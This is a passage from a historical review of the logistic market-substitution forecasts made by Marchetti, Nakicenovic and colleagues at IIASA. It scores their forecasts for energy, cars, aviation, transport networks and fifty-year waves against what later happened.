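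One of Peterka's examples favors the theory. Diesel locomotives went from 1.4 percent of the American fleet in 1939 to 97 percent in 1959. The logit line for these years isn't straight, rising by about 0.33 a year up to 1945 and by about 0.57 a year in the last two years. Peterka's equations produce such a bend when the new technology needs more capital than the old one, and he estimated that diesel needed about 1.6 times as much as steam. However, an extra constant usually improves a fit, and he did not check his estimate against the price of a locomotive.

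Peterka's theory also differs from Marchetti's rule when there are three or more competitors. In the simple version of his model, the ratio between any two shares follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale. He doubted that declining and growing technologies could be independent of the one in transition, and regarded "first in, first out" as a good approximation to a more general law. Both models fit the past well, but they can give quite different forecasts. Peterka found that the ratio of gas to oil had been roughly level, and called the two fuels equivalent competitors in a sense. If that ratio had stayed level, gas would never have overtaken oil, whereas Marchetti and Nakicenovic's charts showed gas going on to dominate the world market.

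F. Fleck, a doctoral student at the University of Karlsruhe, supplied a different kind of theory for the same study. He treated the spread of a technology as the sum of many small, unrelated decisions, much as flu spreads through chance contacts, and showed that this process can produce a logistic curve. The theory's weakness, as Marchetti and Nakicenovic pointed out, is that one can measure its important constants only after the technology has started to spread.

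The hardest criticism of Peterka came from a colleague, Bernard Spinrad, a nuclear engineer from Oregon State University who had joined the energy program in 1978. Spinrad (1979), in *A Generalized Model for Market Substitution*, called Peterka's basic equation "quite vulnerable". In an industry that needs a lot of capital, the price is nearly always above the operating cost of every technology in use, so the equation implies that all of them should grow exponentially, including the uneconomic ones. Spinrad fixed this by treating the industry's growth rate as a charge on capital. But he also noticed that, when all the technologies are added up, the equation implies that the industry earns exactly enough to pay for its own expansion, with no money flowing in or out. Centrally planned economies tried to set prices this way, but in a market economy investors move money between industries according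 to where they expect the best return.

Spinrad (1980), in *Market Substitution Models and Economic Parameters*, asked why anyone builds other technologies if one is the most profitable. He proposed that investors weigh economic merit against confidence, which grows with the number of plants already running because cautious companies build what others have built before. Multiplying the two factors gives the logistic form again and allows different measures of merit. For market economies, he tried a cost model, which ranks technologies by how much they earn above their costs, and a price model, which ranks them by the price their output would have to sell for.

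He then ran all three models on an invented electricity industry with a cheap-to-build technology resembling fossil fuel plants, a more expensive one resembling nuclear, and a very expensive one resembling solar. The growth rates in the table include the replacement of old plants, so an industry with a rate of 2.5 percent a year is not expanding.

| Model | Industry grows 2.5 percent a year | Industry grows 7.5 percent a year |
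|---|---|---|
| Peterka's (self-financing) | Nuclear-like gains slowly, solar-like loses | Both lose share |
| Cost model | Both gain, fairly fast | Nuclear-like gains very fast |
| Price model | Hardly any change | Nuclear-like gains or loses slowly, solar-like loses |

In Peterka's model, fast growth raises the charge on capital, so the nuclear-like plant goes from slightly cheaper than the fossil-like one ($231 against $237 for a kilowatt over a year) to clearly more expensive ($321 against $292). Spinrad objected that a fast-growing industry attracts capital easily. He preferred the price model because its results looked the most reasonable, but he admitted that this judgment was subjective and that his invented cases did not check the models against reality. He offered his model only for trial use until someone had made such a check.

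In Spinrad's comparison, three sets of economic assumptions lead to the same form of equation but to different conclusions about whether the nuclear-like technology wins or loses. The logistic shape is therefore little guide to causes. A forecaster can fit curves to the past without choosing between the three sets, but has to choose in order to predict whether a change in interest rates, taxes or growth will alter the curves.

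### The authors' own warnings

Marchetti and Nakicenovic warned before presenting their charts that the model cannot predict the arrival of a new technology, so the forecaster has to add one by hand. In his lecture, Marchetti described running the American model with no nuclear power and no later source. Gas was then the youngest technology, so the model gave it whatever share the other sources did not take, and it eventually supplied all the country's energy. Marchetti called this result absurd. To keep the later charts reasonable, he and Nakicenovic added nuclear power and, from 2000, a hypothetical source called Solfus (solar or fusion) that spread at the same rate as nuclear.

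Marchetti and Nakicenovic argued that the gap does little harm over a few decades because new sources start so slowly. This is reasonable if the next source starts as slowly as the earlier ones, but that assumption is itself a forecast from the same few fuels. They advised more caution for a country like West Germany, where a new source could take half the market within a generation.

Early growth rates are also unreliable. A new energy source usually begins with what Marchetti and Nakicenovic called an "investment in faith", outside money that lets it expand quickly before it has to cover its own costs. Growth then pauses and resumes at a slower rate. This change appears as a kink in the line on the logit chart, usually at a share of 2 or 3 percent, though gas sometimes kept its early growth rate until it reached 10 percent. They guessed that gas could use existing pipes in towns, so suppliers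 at first had to build only the long-distance lines. Early growth can also be slower than later growth. Oil stayed at about 1 percent of the German market for half a century before its share rose quickly.

A forecaster who fits the line before the kink can be badly wrong. Gas in West Germany showed no kink, and Marchetti and Nakicenovic thought its time constant of 15 years was "suspiciously short". A fuel with 2 percent of the market and that time constant will have 30 percent ten years later. If its growth slows to match oil's time constant of 25 years, it will have 11 percent. When they saw no kink, they often replaced the measured slope with that of earlier fuels in the same country, so some of the lines on their charts are based on judgment instead of a fit.

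Marchetti and Nakicenovic called nuclear power the weakest point. It had about 2 percent of the world market in 1977, too little to determine a slope. The plants under construction or planned implied 5 to 10 percent by 1990. To allow for delays, they assumed 6 percent in 2000, with 10 percent as the alternative.

Marchetti and Nakicenovic called their forecasts exploratory and said that their real work was "centered in the past". But the preface to the same report credits the method with "great predictive power", and they extended the world charts to 2050. They also listed the predictions on which they differed from nearly everyone else in 1979: coal would fade fairly quickly, natural gas would become very important, and solar, geothermal and fusion energy would contribute almost nothing for fifty years.

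## Forecasts for cars, railways, aircraft and long waves, 1980 to 1990

Marchetti and Nakicenovic built their energy model on market shares. In the 1980s they and their IIASA colleague Arnulf Grübler turned to transport and began to fit the same curve to levels, such as the number of cars in a country or the miles of road in a network, which required them to estimate a ceiling each time. Their ceilings for cars and air traffic were mostly far too low, while those for roads and pipelines were much more accurate. Their share forecasts from the same years had mixed results.

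### How many cars a country can hold

Marchetti (1983), in *The Automobile in a System Context*, fitted logistic curves to the number of cars in nine countries. He treated cars as a species filling an ecological niche, with the size of the niche as the curve's ceiling. For each country he tried different ceilings by hand until the points on the logit chart lay on a straight line. He admitted this was "slightly fishy", because the curve's path up to the midpoint hardly depends on the ceiling, but he thought the car statistics were smooth enough to estimate the ceiling fairly precisely. His curves put Europe and Japan close to saturation.

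For seven of the nine countries, national registration figures allow a direct comparison (all numbers are in millions of cars, rounded):

| Country | Marchetti's ceiling | Cars in 1990 | Cars in the early 2020s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 4 | 3.6 | 5 |
| Austria | 3.2 | 3 | 5.2 |
| United Kingdom | 17 | 21 | 34 |
| France | 20 | 23 | 39 |
| Italy | 20 | 27 | 40 |
| West Germany | 19, later 23 | 31 | no separate count |
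| Japan | 21 | 35 | 62 |

All seven countries exceeded their forecast ceilings. Japan had done so by about 1978, before the article came out. Italy reached 10 million cars, the midpoint of its curve, in about 1970 and passed 20 million in about 1983. The number has since doubled. The forecast for Sweden was the most accurate. The country reached 4 million cars around 2000 and now has about a quarter more.

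People had already told Marchetti that West Germany had more than 19 million cars. He answered that growth can overshoot a ceiling and then oscillate around it, as American mining output had done. He fitted the last six years of German data separately, with a new ceiling of 23 million. West Germany already had about 23 million cars in 1980, and the number rose to 31 million by 1990 without oscillating.

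A comparison between countries would have exposed the problem. At 1980 populations, Marchetti's ceilings implied about one car for every three people in Italy and one for every five or six in Japan. The United States already had one car for every two people, and its ceiling of 200 million implied nearly one each. According to the fits, then, Japan would level off with about a fifth as many cars per person as the United States. Marchetti noticed that the American curve was much slower than the others but could not explain why.

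He found that the later a country had started, the shorter its takeover time, and that takeover times plotted on a logarithmic scale fell close to a line. Japan's was 12 years. He relied on this regularity as a check on his ceilings, although he saw that it implied absurdly short times for countries that started around 2000. But the takeover times depend on the ceilings. Japan had about 2.2 million cars in 1965 and 19.8 million in 1977. Those counts give a takeover time of 11 years with a ceiling of 21 million, and 21 years with a ceiling of 62 million. So ceilings that were too low for the late starters would have helped to produce the pattern that seemed to confirm them.

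The American forecast is harder to score because the result depends on whether pickup trucks and sport utility vehicles count as cars. The counts from 1950 to 1977 imply a midpoint in the early 1970s and a takeover time of roughly 70 years. Registered cars have never come near 200 million, because Americans switched to these vehicles, which the government counts as trucks. With them included, the fleet passed 200 million in the late 1990s and now exceeds 250 million. Canada's ceiling of 20 million is hard to score for the same reason.

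Marchetti also thought that societies hold traffic deaths at a set level. In the United States, deaths had risen with the number of cars and then stayed near 25 a year for every 100,000 people, and he found about the same rate in seven of ten countries. He warned that purely technical safety measures might disappoint, since drivers with seat belts would take more risks. By 2023 the American rate was about 12, and Germany's was between 3 and 4. This forecast came from the same belief that a quantity steady for decades had an internal regulator, though it did not use a logistic curve.

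### Cars and horses

The most useful part of Marchetti's article is a test of his own method. He fitted a curve to American car counts from the start of the century to 1935, as if he were working in that year. The curve looked good and gave a ceiling of 25 million cars and a takeover time of 14 years, but the United States has since had more than five times that many cars. He compared the result with Japan's position in the early 1980s, and Japan later went well past its own ceiling.

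Nakicenovic (1986), in *The Automobile Road to Technological Change*, attributed the false ceiling to early cars replacing horses. He compared the numbers of cars and non-farm horses and mules, and found that cars made up 1 percent of the total shortly after 1900, 50 percent in 1917, and practically all of it by 1930, when there were 23 million cars and 0.3 million horses and mules. This gave a time constant of about 15 years. Factory output followed a similar curve about six years earlier, with cars passing buggies and carriages in 1914. He noted that the horse figures were poor, and that counting each horse as one vehicle was a rough approximation because a wagon might need several.

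By 1930 cars had reached their maximum share, but their number could still grow. Growth in car numbers slowed in the late 1920s because cars had finished replacing horses, but analysts at the time concluded that the market was full. Americans soon began to use cars for journeys they had not made by carriage. Nakicenovic's two-stage account fits this history well, but he worked it out half a century later, and nobody in 1930 could have predicted the size of the second stage from the curve for the first.

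Nakicenovic found that the total number of road vehicles had grown steadily by 4.2 percent a year since 1850. A year later, Nakicenovic (1987), in *Transportation and Energy Systems in the U.S.*, instead fitted a logistic curve to the total, with a ceiling of about 350 million vehicles after 2030 and a time constant of about 100 years. The two curves fit the past almost equally well but give very different forecasts. Starting from the 161 million motor vehicles of 1983, growth of 4.2 percent a year would have produced more than 800 million by 2023, while a logistic curve with his constants gives about 295 million. The actual number was about 284 million. The logistic curve forecast the level well, and far better than the extended trend, but its ceiling is still untested.

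### Roads, tracks and pipelines

In the 1987 paper, Nakicenovic fitted curves to most of the American transport system and to world aviation, and reported time constants, which are slightly longer than takeover times.

| Quantity (all levels) | Midpoint | Ceiling | Time constant (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canals, United States | about 1835 | about 4,000 miles | about 30 |
| Main railroad track, United States | 1890 | about 300,000 miles, reached in 1929 | 47 |
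| Surfaced roads, United States | 1946 | 3.5 million miles | 55 |
| World air traffic | 1977 | 40 percent above the mid-1980s level | about 30 |
| Productivity of the largest airliners | 1969 | 1,200 passengers at subsonic speed | 33 |
| Power of piston aircraft engines | 1936 | 3,800 horsepower | about 30 |
| Thrust of jet engines | 1966 | 29,000 kilograms | about 30 |

The canal and railroad curves describe finished growth, so they show only that the shape can fit. The road curve was nearly finished too, with 3.4 million miles surfaced out of an estimated 3.5 million. Nakicenovic expected practically all American roads to have a surface by the end of the century. Total road length has grown little, from 3.85 million miles in 1981 to about 4.2 million. Whether the surfacing forecast came true depends on what counts as a surface. Nakicenovic included stone and other simple surfaces, but current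 federal statistics separate paved roads from unpaved ones, and roughly a third of the mileage is unpaved.

The length of American railroad track began to fall after 1929, and Nakicenovic fitted a logistic decline to it with a time constant of about 125 years. Extending his curve from the roughly 200,000 miles that remained in the 1980s gives about 100,000 miles in 2020. American railroads still operate nearly 140,000 miles of route and carry more than three times as much freight as in 1929. A network can therefore shrink for decades while carrying more freight, so a falling curve of miles may not mean that the industry is declining.

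One forecast for an unfinished network was fairly accurate. Marchetti (1984), in *On the Long-Term History of Energy Markets*, estimated the final length of the main gas pipelines in several European countries. He forecast about 30,000 kilometers for Italy, 60,000 for West Germany and 160,000 for the European Community, with time constants of about 40 years. The networks were then about half built, and he guessed that his ceilings were accurate to within 10 percent. Snam, which runs most of Italy's gas transmission network, now has about 33,000 kilometers of pipeline. Once a main pipeline reaches a region, growing demand can mostly be met by raising the pressure or adding a second pipe on busy routes. This may be why the pipeline ceiling was easier to estimate than the ceiling for Italian cars, since a household could always buy another car.

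### Aircraft

Nakicenovic's clearest failure was his forecast for aviation. He concluded that world air traffic had passed its midpoint in about 1977 and would level off after 2000 at about 40 percent above the volume at the time. Airlines flew about 1.5 trillion passenger-kilometers in 1986, according to the International Civil Aviation Organization. They passed his ceiling by the mid-1990s and flew about 8.7 trillion in 2019, roughly four times the ceiling. Traffic collapsed in the pandemic and had recovered by 2024. Growth had slowed in the years he was fitting, which included two oil shocks and a deep recession, and a logistic curve can represent a slowdown only as the approach to a ceiling.

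His forecasts for the aircraft themselves were bolder. He measured productivity by multiplying seats by speed. The Douglas DC-3 of 1935 produced 7,400 passenger-kilometers an hour and the Boeing 747 of 1969 produced about 500,000, which he estimated was close to half the ceiling. Before the midpoint, he argued, productivity doubles every few years, so a manufacturer can recover from a badly sized aircraft by launching another. After that only one doubling is left, which manufacturers can achieve by stretching an existing design. He therefore expected the 747 to remain the standard long-range aircraft for two decades. He thought a new plane with 700 or 800 seats would be a great risk and a smaller long-range one would most likely fail, but a supersonic plane for 300 to 400 passengers might be a better idea for the early 2000s.

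He was right about the very large plane. Airbus introduced the A380, which can hold more than 800 people in its densest layout, in 2007 and stopped building it in 2021 after delivering 251. The 747 stayed in production until the end of 2022. But he was wrong about the smaller ones. Long-range twin-engine aircraft with 250 to 400 seats, starting with the Boeing 767 and 777 and the Airbus A330, took over most of the market. Airlines still have no supersonic plane.

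The engine curve helps explain the mistake. Nakicenovic thought jet engines were at about 90 percent of their maximum thrust. Engines on later 777 models produce about 52,000 kilograms of thrust, 80 percent more than his ceiling and enough for a large aircraft to cross an ocean on two engines. Airlines could then fly smaller planes directly between more cities at a reasonable cost, with less need to fill a 747 between two large airports. He had treated aircraft size and engine power as separate quantities, each with its own ceiling, but an advance in engines changed which size of aircraft was profitable.

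If his ceiling for aircraft productivity was wrong, it was too high, since no airliner has come close to carrying 1,200 people. A fitted ceiling can be too high or too low.

### Shares in transport

The group also continued to forecast market shares. Marchetti expected Japan to have half of the world's car exports in 1982 and 90 percent by 1996, if no new competitor appeared. In 1996 Japan exported just under 3 million cars, and Germany exported nearly as many. South Korea had become a competitor by then, but a larger reason for the forecast's failure was that Japanese companies had built factories in the United States and Europe, partly in response to limits on their exports. Marchetti had noticed that export figures understated American carmakers' international business because they left out production at foreign factories, but he did not consider that the same could happen with Japan.

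He also projected that planes would overtake cars in American intercity travel in 2025. The curve was close until 1990. In the series that the US Census Bureau used to reprint, planes had about 10 percent of intercity passenger-miles in 1970, 15 percent in 1980 and 18 percent in 1990. A logistic curve that rises from 10 percent in 1970 to 50 percent in 2025 passes through 14 percent in 1980 and 20 percent in 1990. Planes then fell behind the curve. American airlines now fly around 800 billion domestic passenger-miles a year, while people travel well over a trillion by car on rural roads alone. Rural driving is only a rough stand-in for intercity travel, but the comparison suggests that cars are still ahead.

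Nakicenovic made two dated forecasts about the equipment of American cars. He expected catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, to be almost universal in the fleet by 1990, after reaching half of it in 1980. He was right, but the outcome was nearly certain in advance. The law had made converters practically standard on new cars from 1975, so their share of the fleet depended only on how quickly older cars were scrapped. Fisher had pointed out that this mattered for his and Pry's theory, because a smooth curve can come from the replacement of old equipment without any competition between technologies. Emission controls went from almost none to almost all of the new cars at once, yet their share of the fleet rose along a logistic curve because drivers scrapped old cars gradually.

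Nakicenovic saw manual transmissions with four and five speeds gaining on the automatic, and projected that the automatic's share of new cars would fall from more than 80 percent to about 70 percent over two decades. It rose to about 90 percent instead, and manual transmissions have since almost disappeared from new American cars. The automatic gained extra gears and electronic controls, which removed much of the manual's advantage in fuel economy. Nakicenovic described these developments in the same article, but he modeled the four-speed automatic and its three-speed predecessor as one technology.

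The share forecasts were right no more often than the forecasts of levels. They failed when new factories or a better gearbox changed the direction of the market, while forecasts of levels failed when the assumed ceiling was wrong. Errors in share forecasts could not exceed 100 percentage points, but air traffic reached four times its forecast ceiling. The best forecasts of levels were for networks that had obvious physical limits or were already nearly complete.

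### Grübler's book

Grübler's *The Rise and Fall of Infrastructures* (1990) brought this work together. He traced canals, railways, roads and air routes over about 200 years in several countries, and described each network by its ceiling, midpoint and takeover time. He was more careful than his predecessors about the choice of curve. Besides the logistic, he set out several asymmetric curves, including one whose point of fastest growth can lie anywhere between a third and half of the ceiling. He still thought that a lopsided substitution curve usually meant the forecaster had left out a competitor.

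Grübler also tried to explain why faster transport keeps replacing slower transport. He drew on the transport researcher Yacov Zahavi, who had found that people spend a roughly constant amount of time on travel, about 1 to 1.5 hours a day, and about 15 percent of their disposable income. If the time is fixed, people can go farther only by going faster, so they move from horses to trains to cars to planes as their incomes allow. Travel time was only loosely constant in the 13 surveys from 12 countries that Grübler tabulated, with averages ranging from 0.65 hours a day in West Germany to 1.5 hours in Lima. But that range is narrow compared with the differences in speed, since a jet is about 200 times as fast as a walker.

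This argument led Grübler to a better forecast than the curves had. He concluded that air transport suited future needs best and would grow at a rate that planners had possibly not yet realized. He also thought that better communications would add to travel rather than replace it, so the information age was unlikely to interrupt the long growth in passenger transport. Both predictions held for the next three decades, apart from the pandemic. Three years earlier, Nakicenovic's curve had put air traffic within 40 percent of its ceiling. The two men worked in the same program, but their forecasts differed because Grübler reasoned about what travelers want.

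Soon afterward, Grübler and Nakicenovic returned to the idea of a ceiling with a world scenario in which car numbers and air travel reached limits, because markets in the leading countries were full and people were less willing to accept pollution and congestion. They presented it as a challenge to economists' models, which projected high growth. World air traffic has since more than quadrupled, so the limit on flying did not hold. Their case was stronger for driving in rich countries. Americans drove about as much per person in 2019 as in the mid-2000s, after decades of growth, though the slowdown came later than the IIASA curves for European cars implied.

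### The fifty-year waves

If large systems all take about fifty years to saturate, the whole economy may follow a cycle of the same length. In the 1920s, the Soviet economist Nikolai Kondratieff described waves of about fifty years in prices and other statistics. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter later attributed these waves to clusters of innovations. In his account, a group of new industries drives growth until their markets are full, and a depression follows until the next group takes over.

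In *Patterns of Change*, Nakicenovic (1985) looked for a link between these waves and substitution in American data on prices, energy, steel and ships. He found that energy use per dollar of output rose above its trend and then fell, with peaks in about 1880, about 1915 and the 1970s. In the same periods animal feed, coal and oil each reached their highest share of the energy market. The spacing of transport networks seemed to fit as well, with the midpoints for canals, railroads and surfaced roads about 55 years apart.

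Each of these regularities is weaker on inspection. The gaps between peaks in energy use average close to fifty years, but one is 35 years and the other about 60. Steel production turned one or two decades earlier than prices. Nakicenovic suggested that steel responds early because it goes into ships, factories and other large investments. This is plausible, but in a fifty-year cycle every date is within 25 years of a peak, so allowing a lead of up to twenty years makes almost any series fit. A fourth network on the same schedule as the railroads and roads would have its midpoint in about 2001. Nakicenovic's curve for air traffic had its midpoint in 1977, though it measured traffic rather than network length.

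The main criticism concerns how he extracted the waves. He removed the long-term trend by dividing each series by its own 50-year moving average, then smoothed the result with a 15-year moving average. Together, these steps preserve 93 percent of the size of a fluctuation that repeats every 40 years and 86 percent of a 50-year one. They halve a 25-year fluctuation, reduce a 200-year one by 90 percent, and remove a 15-year one entirely. Any irregular series will therefore show swings lasting several decades after this procedure, whether or not the economy has a fifty-year rhythm. Eugen Slutsky, a statistician at Kondratieff's own institute in Moscow, showed in 1927 that averaging random numbers can produce convincing waves.

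Nakicenovic had anticipated part of this criticism. He removed the trend from the energy data in three ways, using the moving average, an exponential curve and a logistic curve, and found that the turning points moved little. The largest change was in the first trough, which he dated to 1897 by one method and 1883 by the others. This is a fair reply to the charge that he chose a convenient trend, but it does not address the smoothing, because he applied the same 15-year average in all three cases. He also left open whether the link between energy substitution and the waves held in other countries. The British economist Solomos Solomou, who examined output in the major economies from 1850 to 1973, reported irregular swings of around twenty years and no fifty-year wave.

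Marchetti answered such doubts by looking at physical quantities, which he thought more fundamental than money. He fitted a regular wave to the ups and downs of American energy and electricity use, and noticed that energy prices had shot up for about ten years at the start of each downswing. In 1984 he used this pattern to forecast that oil prices would soon fall substantially and that the recession would last another ten years.

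Oil prices fell by about half in 1986. Many analysts had expected high prices to last, so this was a notable success for the theory. The theory put the next spike in the 2030s, but oil rose steeply after 2003, and in 2011 and 2012 its average price was above that of 1980 even after inflation. The forecast about the recession failed within a year or two. The world economy grew by more than 4 percent in 1984 and again in 1988, and the United States did not have another recession until 1990.

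Grübler suggested that the next upswing would start around the turn of the millennium and that its growth might be more in quality than in quantity. Grübler and Nowotny (1990), in *Towards the Fifth Kondratiev Upswing*, also looked for signs of it. American productivity offers some support, since output per hour grew by about 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, twice the rate of the previous two decades. Growth then fell back to about 1.5 percent, and the worst recession since the 1930s began in late 2007, when an upswing that started around 2000 should have been in its early years. A supporter could instead cite world output, which grew quickly until 2008 because of China and India, or move the start of the upswing to a later date. The forecast can hardly be proved wrong without an agreed indicator and a date fixed in advance.

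The succession of networks also implied a successor to the airplane. In *Toward Green Mobility*, Ausubel, Marchetti and Meyer projected transport 50 to 100 years ahead and gave a large part to maglevs, trains held above the track by magnets. They stressed that new kinds of transport spread slowly, so the forecast has decades to run, but maglevs have started slowly even by that standard. The only high-speed maglev line in commercial service is the 30-kilometer one that Shanghai opened in the early 2000s. Germany canceled its planned Munich line in 2008. Japan is building a line from Tokyo to Nagoya, which its railway company first planned to open in 2027 and now expects to open no earlier than the mid-2030s.

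## The energy forecasts compared with what happened, 1980 to 2025

The energy forecasts are the fairest test of the logistic substitution model, because the model's longest data series and best backcasts were for energy. Marchetti and Nakicenovic published their main set in December 1979, covering the world, ten countries, and the European members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Most of the dates they named have now passed. Their forecasts for coal, oil and gas were badly wrong, much less accurate than assuming the 1974 shares would not change. They did best on nuclear power, where they had too little data to fit a reliable line and relied mainly on judgment.

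### Countries expected to give up oil

Small energy systems had changed fastest, so the national forecasts had the earliest dates. The table compares the most specific national forecasts with later shares of primary energy. The shares are rounded from International Energy Agency (IEA) and national government statistics.

| Country or group | Forecast in 1979 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Coal gone in 1980, oil in 1990 | Coal 6 percent in 1980 and 13 percent in 1990; oil 37 percent in 1990 |
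| Belgium | Oil gone in 1990, coal around 2000 | Oil 38 percent in 1990; coal 14 percent in 2000 |
| West Germany | Oil virtually gone in 2000 | Oil 38 percent of united Germany's energy in 2000 |
| United Kingdom | Oil virtually gone in 2000; gas leading for several decades | Gas about 40 percent in 2000, oil about a third |
| OECD Europe | Gas leading in 2000, oil near 10 percent | Oil about 40 percent in 2000, gas 22 percent |
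| Italy | Gas leading by about 1990 | Oil about half in 2000, gas a third |
| Canada | Gas leading in 2000 | Oil about 35 percent in 2000, gas about 30 percent |
| Japan | Oil, gas and nuclear power equal around 2000; oil gone around 2030 | Oil 49 percent in 2000, nuclear power 16, gas 13; oil still over a third in the early 2020s |
| United States | Gas leading until about 2030 | Oil 39 percent in 2000, gas 24; oil 38 percent in 2023, gas 36 |

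All of these countries still depend heavily on oil. The Dutch coal forecast failed first. Coal had a small share when the report came out, but power stations then returned to it, and its share doubled during the 1980s. The forecast for OECD Europe covered by far the largest market. Oil had nearly 60 percent of that market in 1974. The logistic forecast of oil's share in 2000 was 30 percentage points too low, while a forecast of no change would have been about 20 points too high.

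The forecasts gave early dates for the end of oil because gas was gaining market share quickly. In West Germany gas had about 10 percent of the market in 1973 and a time constant of 15 years, which means a slope of 4.595/15, or 0.306 a year. At that rate gas would go from 10 percent to more than 90 percent in 15 years unless a newer competitor stopped it, leaving almost no market for oil. Gas actually supplied about 16 percent of West Germany's energy in 1988.

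Oil's share would also have had to fall about as fast as gas's was rising. Oil supplied roughly 60 percent of Belgium's energy in 1973. A fall to 1 percent by 1990 is a drop of 5.0 units on the logit scale in 17 years, or 0.29 a year, which corresponds to a time constant of about 16 years.

Marchetti and Nakicenovic called the Belgian result "a bit hard to swallow on technical grounds" and asked how cars would run in 1995. They thought methanol made from coal or gas was possible, but considered electric and hydrogen cars improbable so soon. They also wondered whether they had overestimated the growth of gas, but found that slower growth after gas reached 10 percent would delay the end of oil by only a few years. They concluded that, if their method could predict, something drastic would happen to cars within 20 years, probably in Belgium, the Netherlands or West Germany. Nearly all cars in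 those countries still ran on gasoline or diesel in 2000. Their doubt was well founded, but a model that contains only market shares cannot account for cars' need for liquid fuel.

A few national forecasts were partly right. Gas became Britain's largest source of energy in the late 1990s, although oil did not disappear. Austria had a time constant of about 100 years, and the report suggested that only improbably fast growth in nuclear power could end its dependence on oil within thirty years. Austrians had already voted against opening their one finished nuclear plant, and oil still supplied about 40 percent of their energy three decades later. In the United States, gas's share of energy came within two percentage points of oil's by 2023 because shale gas production had grown since the mid-2000s. Marchetti and Nakicenovic had mentioned that less accessible American gas might be needed, but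 they expected gas to lead much earlier.

The report also contained forecasts for smaller parts of the energy system:

- **American coal mining.** Longwall machines, which shear coal from a long face, would become the main underground method within 20 years. They produced about half of underground coal by around 2000, so this was a success. But the report also expected underground mining to disappear in about 50 years, and it still produces more than a third of American coal.
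- **American electricity.** Nuclear power would drive out oil and gas before the end of the century. Gas produced 16 percent of the country's electricity in 2000 and more than 40 percent in 2023.
- **West German electricity.** Nuclear power would take over coal's dominant role with a time constant of about 20 years. It reached about a third of the country's electricity in the late 1980s and then stopped gaining. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023.
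- **West German heating.** District heating, which pipes hot water from a central plant, would have a great future among the energy grids. It now heats about 15 percent of German homes, while gas heats about half.

### Nuclear power, set mostly by hand

For most countries, as in the world model, Marchetti and Nakicenovic set nuclear power's future share by hand, usually below what the industry's construction plans implied. These shares can be compared with the outcome, but the comparison does little to test the logistic law, because the figures are mostly assumptions that went into the model.

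| System | Year | Share in the 1979 report (percent) | Actual share (percent, rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1980 | 8 | 8 |
| United Kingdom | 1986 | 6 | 7 |
| Japan | 1988 | 7 | 11 |
| World, without hydropower | 2000 | 6 | 7 |
| OECD Europe | 2000 | 10 | 14 |
| United States | 2000 | 10 | 8 |
| Canada | 2000 | 16 | 8 |
| Italy | 2000 | 10 | 0 |

The figure for West Germany was also close. The industry's plans implied nuclear energy equal to 90 million tons of coal in 1985, but Marchetti and Nakicenovic used 50 million. West German reactors generated about 126 billion kilowatt-hours that year, or 47 million tons at the report's conversion rate.

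Discounting the plans was a good decision. The world's plans in 1977 implied at least 430 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1990, but the actual figure was about 320. American plans implied about twice the country's actual 1990 capacity. Extrapolating the early data would have been even less accurate. Marchetti and Nakicenovic found that, without a slowdown, nuclear power would supply more than 60 percent of American electricity in 2000. They assumed that growth would slow after the first few percent and forecast a share of about 30 percent. The actual share was 20 percent.

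This forecast was easier than the others because most of the reactors were already under construction in the 1980s, and because a small share leaves little room for a large error in percentage points, at least on the low side. The assumption did poorly after 2000. Nuclear power had about 5 percent of the world market in 2020, but it would have reached about 19 percent if it had kept rising along the line that took it from 1 percent in the early 1970s to 6 percent in 2000.

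Nuclear power is a test of Fisher and Pry's rule that a substitution will run to completion once it reaches a few percent of the market. It was the only major new energy source to pass that threshold in the last decade of their data, and its world share peaked around 2000 at about 7 percent. It went much further in France, where its share rose from 8 percent in 1980 to about 37 percent in 1990, then leveled off near 40 percent. The rise implies a time constant of 24 years, about half the 50 years that Marchetti and Nakicenovic found for France's older fuels.

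### The world's energy mix in 2000 and 2020

The 1979 report forecast worldwide declines for coal and oil, a large role for gas, and very little energy from solar, geothermal or fusion before 2029. Checking these forecasts requires a consistent way of counting energy, because some sources produce electricity directly and others produce heat.

Marchetti and Nakicenovic counted each unit of nuclear electricity as three units of primary energy, since a nuclear plant turns about a third of its heat into electricity. The main modern source is the *Statistical Review of World Energy*, which BP published until the Energy Institute took it over in 2023. For years the review counted electricity from nuclear, hydro, wind and solar plants as the fuel a fossil-fuel power station would have needed to produce it, recently about 2.5 units for every unit of electricity. In 2025 the Energy Institute began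 counting hydro, wind and solar electricity one for one, and nuclear electricity three for one.

The choice of method makes a large difference for new sources. Solar plants generated about 2,100 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024, which was about 3 percent of the world's energy by the old method but a little over 1 percent by the new one. The figures for coal, oil and gas change much less.

The actual shares below come from the older method, with hydropower removed to match the 1979 report. The forecast shares for 2000 come from *Energy scenarios* (Devezas, LePoire and colleagues, 2008), which compared Marchetti's 1977 chart with the outcome. For 2020, oil and coal follow straight logit lines from those shares to their 2030 shares in a run by IIASA's energy program, which were 7 percent for oil and 2 percent for coal. Nuclear power and Solfus continue from their assumed shares in 2000 with a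 slope of 0.066 a year, and gas makes up the remainder.

| Source | 1974 (percent) | 2000, forecast | 2000, actual | 2020, forecast | 2020, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 51 | 25 | 42 | 11 | 34 |
| Coal | 29 | 10 | 27 | 3 | 29 |
| Gas | 19 | 52 | 24 | 63 | 27 |
| Nuclear | 1 | 6 (assumed) | 7 | 19 (assumed) | 5 |
| Solar, or Solfus | 0 | 1 (assumed) | 0 | 4 (assumed) | 1 |
| Wind, biofuels and others | 0 | none | 1 | none | 5 |

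The actual shares do not add to exactly 100 because of rounding. The forecast for 2000 adds to only 94 because it combines two charts. Marchetti's 1977 version left 13 percent for everything except the three fossil fuels, more than nuclear power and Solfus would fill under the 1979 report's assumptions. Gas was therefore probably a few points higher on the 1979 chart, which would make its error larger.

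The forecasts for oil and gas were right only in general direction. Oil's share fell after the 1970s and gas's share rose, but gas needed to rise by 0.059 a year on the logit scale to get from 19 percent to the forecast 52 percent by 2000, and it rose by only 0.011. The coal forecast was wrong even in direction over the longer period. Coal had the same share in 2020 as in 1974, and the world now burns about two and a half times as much coal because it uses far more energy.

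The errors for oil, coal and gas are closely related because the shares must add up to 100 percent. The forecast for 2000 was 17 percentage points too low for oil and 17 too low for coal, and it was 28 points too high for gas and 6 too high for other sources. A good forecast for gas would therefore have required better forecasts for oil and coal.

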